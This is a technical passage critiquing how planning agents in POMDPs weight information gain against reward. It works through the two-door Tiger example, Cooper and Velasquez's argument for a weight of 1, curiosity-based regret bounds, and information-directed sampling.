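The loss is never negative, because no policy has a higher J than the Bayes-optimal one. So adding an information term cannot increase the reward a planner expects if it already allows for its future observations, looks far enough ahead and has the right model. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that expected free energy makes the agent seek information "beyond what is necessary for solving a particular task". They see this as an advantage because it makes the agent curious.

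The loss is often small. If the designer counts only what the agent learns by listening, the Bayes-optimal policy already collects 0.659 of the 0.693 nats available, so at a weight of 1 the agent can lose at most 0.034 units. At a weight of 50, it waits for a lead of 4 and loses 0.97 units. In a world that keeps producing new things to learn, such as the one with the shuffled tiger, the loss has no such limit.

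A gain is possible only if one of the conditions fails. The planner may ignore its future observations, like the naive one, or not look far enough ahead to include the benefit, or its model may be wrong. For example, suppose the agent believes that its hearing is right 85% of the time when the true figure is 65%. It stops at a lead of 3, the best stopping point under its model, and earns −12.15 on average. With the bonus of 50 per nat, it waits for a lead of 4 and earns −9.80, an improvement of 2.35. The same bonus lowered average earnings by 0.97 when the model was right.

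That gain is partly luck, because the agent computes its information gain from the same faulty model, so the bonus does not direct it towards the mistake. An agent that is certain its hearing is 85% accurate expects to learn nothing about that accuracy, however often the reports disagree. It would have to assign some probability to other accuracies before the information term could lead it to check.

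## How much weight information should get

A bonus for information can help a planner that looks too few steps ahead, but it can also make a good planner collect less reward. Which of these happens depends on the information weight w, the number that multiplies information gain when a designer adds it to reward. Designers usually find w by trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez claim that active inference makes this unnecessary, because its theory fixes the weight at 1.

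### Rewards that depend on beliefs

The claim concerns the ρ-POMDP, which Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, defined in 2010. This is the extension of the POMDP, mentioned earlier, in which the reward is a function ρ(b, a) of the agent's belief. An agent that also values information has

ρ(b, a) = expected reward + w × information gain

Araya-López and colleagues anticipate the objection that a well-posed problem would never need a reward for information, because information is "always a means, not an end". They reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use. A surveillance robot, for example, may have to report what is in an area before anyone has decided how to respond. It is also hard to use a reward on states to specify the goal of knowing where a hidden object is, since the agent may locate the object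 by searching every other place, without ever seeing it.

They prove that if ρ is convex in the belief, so is the value function, and planners built for ordinary POMDPs need only small changes. Their main example, the negative entropy of the belief, is convex, but Wei showed that information gain is concave. In the two-door example with a weight of 50, a belief of 0.5 is worth about 38 and certainty is worth only 10, so the value function is not convex. When the hidden state never changes, a designer can avoid this by using the equivalent reward described earlier, which is convex and depends on how little uncertainty remains at the end.

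*POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) gives a more general solution that replaces convexity with the assumption that ρ is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it changes as the belief changes. The value function then has such a limit too, so a planner can use the value of one belief to bound the values of nearby ones. Earlier results for unlimited horizons required a discount factor below 0.5, which few applications use, and Molloy extends them to every discount factor below 1. Entropy is not Lipschitz, since its slope becomes infinite near certainty, but the information gain from an 85% reliable listen is, because its slope never exceeds 1.21 nats per unit of belief.

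These results help an agent plan once it has a ρ, but they do not determine w.

### The argument for a weight of 1

Cooper and Velasquez start with problems in which the agent makes observations and then commits to a final choice, as at the two doors. Their agent minimises a recursive expected free energy:

G(observe) = penalty − information gain + average of the lowest G at the next belief

G(commit) = −expected reward

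Reversing the signs gives the Bellman equation of a ρ-POMDP with w = 1. The two agents make the same final choices, and if they make the same choices with n steps left, they also do so with n + 1, so they follow the same policy.

A second proof covers problems in which the agent also moves, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden part of the state. It applies to scanning a bridge for cracks but not to drilling into it, because drilling changes what the agent is measuring.

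The equivalence is correct, but the first line of the definition already gives information gain a weight of 1. Cooper and Velasquez justify this weight by saying that reward and information come from one variational bound and share a unit, the nat. The derivation of that bound is disputed, as discussed earlier. Even if we accept the bound, it sets the weight relative to log preferences, so a designer still has to decide how many nats a unit of reward is worth. Cooper and Velasquez use the rewards directly as log preferences, which they say avoids hidden tuning, but this in effect sets the temperature to 1.

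### How a weight of 1 performed

They compared planners that differ only in w and look the same number of steps ahead:

- **Diagnosis.** The agent must identify one of four conditions with two tests that are 80% reliable. A correct answer earns 10, a wrong one −50, and each test −1.
- **Bandit.** One of four options pays 10 and the others pay 1. The agent can inspect options before choosing.
- **Tileworld.** In this search for a hidden target, described earlier, each scan indicates with 80% reliability which part of the grid contains the target.
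- **RockSample.** A robot moves among rocks that may be good (10) or bad (−10), and can check them from a distance. RockSample[7,8] has a 7-by-7 grid and eight rocks.
- **Inspection.** The agent tests components for faults. Missing a fault earns −50 and a false alarm −5.
- **Testbed.** This resembles the two doors, with 75% reliable tests, a penalty of 0.1 per test, and rewards of 1 and −1.

The table gives average reward.

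| Problem | Reward only (w = 0) | w = 1 | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −2.37 | −1.50 | −3.63 (w = 100) |
| Bandit | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 (w = 100) |
| Tileworld, 6×6 | −21.47 | −21.13 | −24.31 (w = 100) |
| RockSample[5,3] | 14.00 | 15.67 | 15.67 (w = 5) |
| RockSample[7,4] | 14.39 | 15.47 | 13.47 (w = 5) |
| RockSample[7,8] | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (w = 5) |
| RockSample[11,11] | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.66 (w = 5) |
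| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 (w = 5) |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 (w = 5) |
| Testbed | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.40 (w = 50) |

A weight of 1 did well on most of these problems. It also raised success from 89.2% to 97.1% in Diagnosis and from 2.5% to 66.5% on an 8-by-8 Tileworld. But the reward-only planner earned more on the testbed and clearly more on the smaller inspection task, although a weight of 1 improved accuracy there from 73.0% to 87.9%. A weight of 5 earned more on RockSample[7,8] and on the larger inspection task, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance. In a separate navigation task, an agent that headed for the most likely cell beat the agent with the information term on all three grid sizes.

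The weights of 50 and 100 are less of a challenge than they seem. Cooper and Velasquez's discussion makes clear that they tuned these weights to maximise success, not reward. A high weight leads to extra tests, which improve accuracy but reduce reward. The search included a weight of 1, so a weight tuned for reward would have earned at least as much as 1 did, apart from sampling error. In their sweep, reward was highest at a weight of 1 for Tiger and Bandit and at 0.5 for Diagnosis, Tileworld and the testbed.

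### Why the bonus helped

The Diagnosis result is simple enough to reconstruct. Each test concerns one of two yes-or-no features of the condition, so the agent needs a lead in the reports on each. Requiring the same lead on both features gives these figures:

| Lead on each feature | Chance of a correct diagnosis | Expected tests | Expected reward | Planner with matching results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
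| 2 | 88.6% | 5.9 | −2.73 | Reward only |
| 3 | 96.9% | 9.7 | −1.52 | w = 1 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 13.2 | −3.70 | w = 100 |

The reward-only planner looked three tests ahead. At a lead of 2 on both features, it valued stopping at 3.149 and testing further at 3.114, so it stopped too early. The next test yields 0.045 nats of information, which at a weight of 1 is enough to reverse the decision. Because the two values differ by only 0.035, a weight of about 0.4 would also have worked. In another comparison, a weight of 20 earned −1.75, which again fits waiting for a lead of 3. A reward-only planner that looked five tests ahead would wait for a lead of 3 without any bonus.

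The small margin may also explain why the benefit is fragile. When the planners looked only two tests ahead, both stopped at a lead of 2 and performed alike. When they looked three ahead but discounted later rewards, the gain in success rate fell from 7.8 percentage points to 1.0 at a discount factor of 0.95. At 0.90, the reward-only planner did better.

On the 8-by-8 Tileworld, the reward-only planner looked two scans ahead. It guessed a cell at once because doing so is worth −49.06, while guessing after two scans is worth −49.60. Guessing after four scans is worth −47.86, so a planner that looked four scans ahead would at least begin to scan.

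This case also raises doubt about which weight the experiments tested. Two scans provide 0.39 nats of information, which improves −49.60 only to −49.21. If the horizon of two means two scans before a guess, an agent with a weight of 1 should therefore also guess immediately. Measured in bits, the same information is 0.56, which gives −49.04, just enough to make scanning worthwhile.

A Tiger result supports the same conclusion. With a weight of 20, an agent that looked one step ahead listened 4.25 times on average, which is consistent with waiting for a lead of 3. At a lead of 2, the next listen brings 0.035 nats, worth 0.70 at that weight. This is less than the penalty of 1, so the agent should have stopped there. Measured in bits, the same information is worth 1.01, slightly more than the penalty, so the agent should listen again.

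Both results suggest that the program measured information in bits, which would make its weight 1.44 per nat. Cooper and Velasquez say the choice of unit makes no practical difference, because weights from 0.5 to 2 earned nearly the same reward. But on the larger grid, the choice of unit could determine whether the agent scans at all.

### A threshold for listening

Cooper and Velasquez also offer a formula to predict when a weight of 1 is suitable. For two equally likely states and an agent that may observe once before it commits, the lowest weight at which it observes is

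threshold = [penalty − (accuracy − ½) × (reward if right − reward if wrong)] ÷ information gain

For Tiger, the formula gives (1 − 0.35 × 110) ÷ 0.270, or about −139, while their table gives −5.04. Both are negative, so the agent listens even if it gives no weight to information. For the testbed, the formula gives −3.06 but the table gives +0.60. This discrepancy matters more because they use the positive value to explain why a weight of 1 leads to too many tests there.

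Even with the right numbers, the threshold would not justify a weight of 1. The agent makes a first observation at any weight above −139, which includes 0 and 1,000. Whether a weight is good depends on when the agent stops observing. On the testbed, the results are consistent with the reward-only planner stopping at a lead of 2 and the planner with a weight of 1 stopping at a lead of 3.

They also generated 100 random two-state problems and searched for the best weight in each. They counted a weight of 1 as near-optimal if its reward was within 5% or 0.5 units of the best, whichever was larger. It was near-optimal in 9% of problems when the agent looked one step ahead, 22% at two steps and 32% at three. Cooper and Velasquez emphasise that the share rises as the agent looks further ahead, but even at three steps a weight of 1 was not near-optimal in about two thirds of the problems.

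### Changing the units of reward

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by k. The objective with a weight of 1 becomes

k × reward + information gain = k × (reward + information gain ÷ k)

so the agent acts as if the rewards were unchanged and the weight were 1/k. A company that records its costs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every reward by 100 and reduces the weight to 0.01.

The best weight in the testbed sweep was 0.5, and doubling all the rewards would raise it to 1. The claim that a weight of 1 needs no tuning therefore depends on someone having chosen suitable reward units. The benchmarks use prizes of about 10 and test penalties of about 1, so the penalty for a test is usually larger than the information it provides in nats. This keeps a weight of 1 from causing much unnecessary testing.

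The choice can change what the agent does at the two doors. Dividing all the rewards by 200 makes the prize worth 0.05, the tiger −0.5 and a listen −0.005. For an agent that looks one step ahead, the expected free energy of listening is then 0.005 − 0.270 = −0.265. Opening a door gives 0.225 − 0.693 = −0.468, which is lower and therefore better. The agent opens a door at once to learn where the tiger is, despite an even chance of meeting it. It would do this whenever the rewards were divided by more than about 104.

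Cooper and Velasquez prevent this by giving final choices no information gain. Opening a door then scores 0.225, so the agent listens. The rule is sensible, since an agent cannot use what it learns after its last decision. But on that reasoning information is a means to reward, whereas the information term was supposed to make it valuable for its own sake. If the agent sees what is behind the door, the general formula for expected free energy includes that information gain.

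The rule has a different effect on an agent that plans the whole episode. As shown earlier, the weight doesn't affect this agent if opening a door counts as informative. Under the rule, only listening counts as informative, so a high enough weight makes the agent listen too long. With the original rewards, the weight must exceed about 37 before the agent waits for a lead of 4, which lowers its expected reward from 5.16 to 4.19.

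All weights from 0 to about 37 therefore produce the same policy, so tests on Tiger can't show that a weight of 1 is better than any other in that range. The average rewards were similar, at 5.15 for the reward-only planner, 5.23 for a weight of 1 and 5.19 for a weight of 20, each with a standard error of about 0.1.

### An adjustable weight with guarantees

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, published in February, keep the weight adjustable and ask how large it must be. Their agent repeatedly chooses a query x, such as where to place a sensor, and observes an outcome y. It wants to learn a fixed unknown s while avoiding bad outcomes. It picks the query with the highest

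β × (information gain about s) − E[h(y)]

Here β is the information weight. The function h(y) is a non-negative estimate of an outcome's regret, which is how far the outcome falls short of the best one. The agent may not know its true regret, so h can change as the agent learns.

Their "sufficient curiosity" condition is

β ≥ the smallest value, over all queries, of E[h(y)] ÷ information gain

At least one query then has a score of zero or more, so the chosen query does too, and its expected regret according to h is at most β times the information it provides. The total information the agent can gain is limited, so its total expected regret is also limited.

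In the two-door problem, if we measure regret from the prize of 10, listening has a regret of 11 and a ratio of 11 ÷ 0.270, or about 41. Opening a door has a ratio of 55 ÷ 0.693, or about 79. The condition therefore requires a weight of at least 41 for the first move. An agent that plans the whole episode plays perfectly at a weight of 1, so the condition is sufficient for the proofs but not necessary for good behaviour. Unlike a fixed weight, the required weight adjusts to the units of reward, so dividing the rewards by 200 also divides it by 200.

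The first theorem concerns learning. Let H₀ be the entropy of the agent's initial belief over a discrete set of hypotheses. To reduce the expected probability of all the wrong ones to ε, it is enough to make

T ≥ (largest β used) × H₀ ÷ (A × ε)

queries. The number A is the least amount, at any query, by which the wrong hypotheses on average predict a higher h than the true one. With four equally likely hypotheses, β = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the agent needs 111 queries. The proof limits the average over those queries, which is weaker than the eventual certainty in the paper's definition of consistency. It also measures how well the agent can tell hypotheses apart through h alone. An agent with no preferences has h = 0 everywhere, so A is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if each query is highly informative.

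The second theorem bounds total regret after T queries, for an agent that models an unknown function as a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth functions):

regret ≤ (largest β used) × I_T + L × c_T × √(T × I_T) + Σ Bₜ

I_T is the most information that T queries can provide, L measures how sharply regret changes with the outcome, and c_T combines several slowly growing or constant factors. Bₜ is the largest error in the stand-in h at step t.

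If that error stays at B, the last term is B × T, so the bound grows linearly with the number of queries however curious the agent is. Regret itself can also grow linearly. If h always ranks the second-best option first, an agent that follows it loses the difference in value between the top two options on every query. Li and colleagues found nearly linear growth when they simulated placing energy resources in a power grid with a stand-in that gave service to priority areas five times its proper importance. When the agent learned the preferences from comparisons between outcomes, regret levelled off.

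They also tested errors on a one-dimensional function, using

h(y) = |y − y*| + b(y − y*)

where y* is the best value available. With b = 2, this is minus the shortfall for any outcome below y*, so the agent prefers worse outcomes. In one version b stayed at 2, and in the others it decayed, which ended the reversal after about 35 queries or 3. The test confirms that lasting errors lead to more regret, but it uses an objective that points the wrong way, which is a more serious fault than a slightly inaccurate one.

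Noise can make the bound grow linearly with T even when h is accurate. In that one-dimensional problem, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so E|y − y*| is at least 0.04 for every query. Sufficient curiosity then requires β times the information gain to be at least 0.04 at every query, and the first term of the bound is at least 0.04 × T. The agent's actual regret may still level off, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

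Li and colleagues give practical advice that partly conflicts. They suggest raising β when the expected information gain is small, but also starting with a large β and lowering it as the agent grows confident. A confident agent usually has little left to learn, so β should rise under the first rule and fall under the second. A third, more usable suggestion is to start with a moderate weight, raise it if the information term stays small, and stop when the agent's estimates no longer improve. In their simulations of chemical plumes, agents needed larger weights when the sensor readings revealed less about the unknown, but too large a weight made their estimates worse. They say that finding good schedules for β is still an open problem, and that their guarantees may weaken when the agent cannot observe everything or its model is wrong.

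### A ratio instead of a sum

Information-directed sampling avoids the exchange rate altogether. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed that an agent should choose the action, or random mixture of actions, with the lowest

information ratio = (expected regret)² ÷ information gain about the best action

Multiplying every reward by k multiplies every ratio by k², so the choice stays the same. Measuring information in bits instead of nats makes no difference either.

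The denominator counts only information about which action is best. The coin in the other room contributes nothing, so the agent will not give up reward to see it. The ratio also counts observations that are useful only in combination. Another method, knowledge gradient, values an observation by how much it alone would improve the next decision. It therefore assigns zero value to the second listen at the two doors, although the 0.145 nats from that listen help the agent reach a useful lead. Russo and Van Roy show that an agent using knowledge gradient can keep choosing a poor action forever for a similar reason.

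The ratio also leads to a regret bound without a weight. Suppose it never exceeds Γ. The expected regret of each step is then at most the square root of Γ times that step's information gain. The gains over all steps add up to no more than the initial entropy H of the best action, so

total expected regret after T steps ≤ √(Γ × H × T)

Average regret per step therefore falls towards zero as long as Γ stays bounded. Russo and Van Roy also report that the method beat standard alternatives in simulations of three common types of bandit problem. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) shows that the information ratio can also bound regret when an adversary chooses the losses.

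Cooper and Velasquez mention information-directed sampling but leave a comparison to later work. The two-door problem gives some idea of how it might perform. If opening a door counts as giving no information, the agent listens until it has a lead of 2. Opening a door then has an expected regret of 3.32, against 11 for listening, and the information ratio is lowest when the agent listens with probability 3.32 ÷ (11 − 3.32) = 0.43. At a lead of 3, that probability is 0.06. The agent's expected total reward is about 4.4, compared with 5.16 for the Bayes-optimal policy. This result would be the same in any units of reward.

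However, if the agent counts the information it would gain by seeing what is behind the door, it opens a door about 96% of the time after the first report, and its expected total falls to about −7. The method does not plan ahead, and it is designed for long series of decisions in which what the agent learns from one choice improves later ones. With the ratio, the designer doesn't need to choose a weight but still has to decide whether to count information from the last action.
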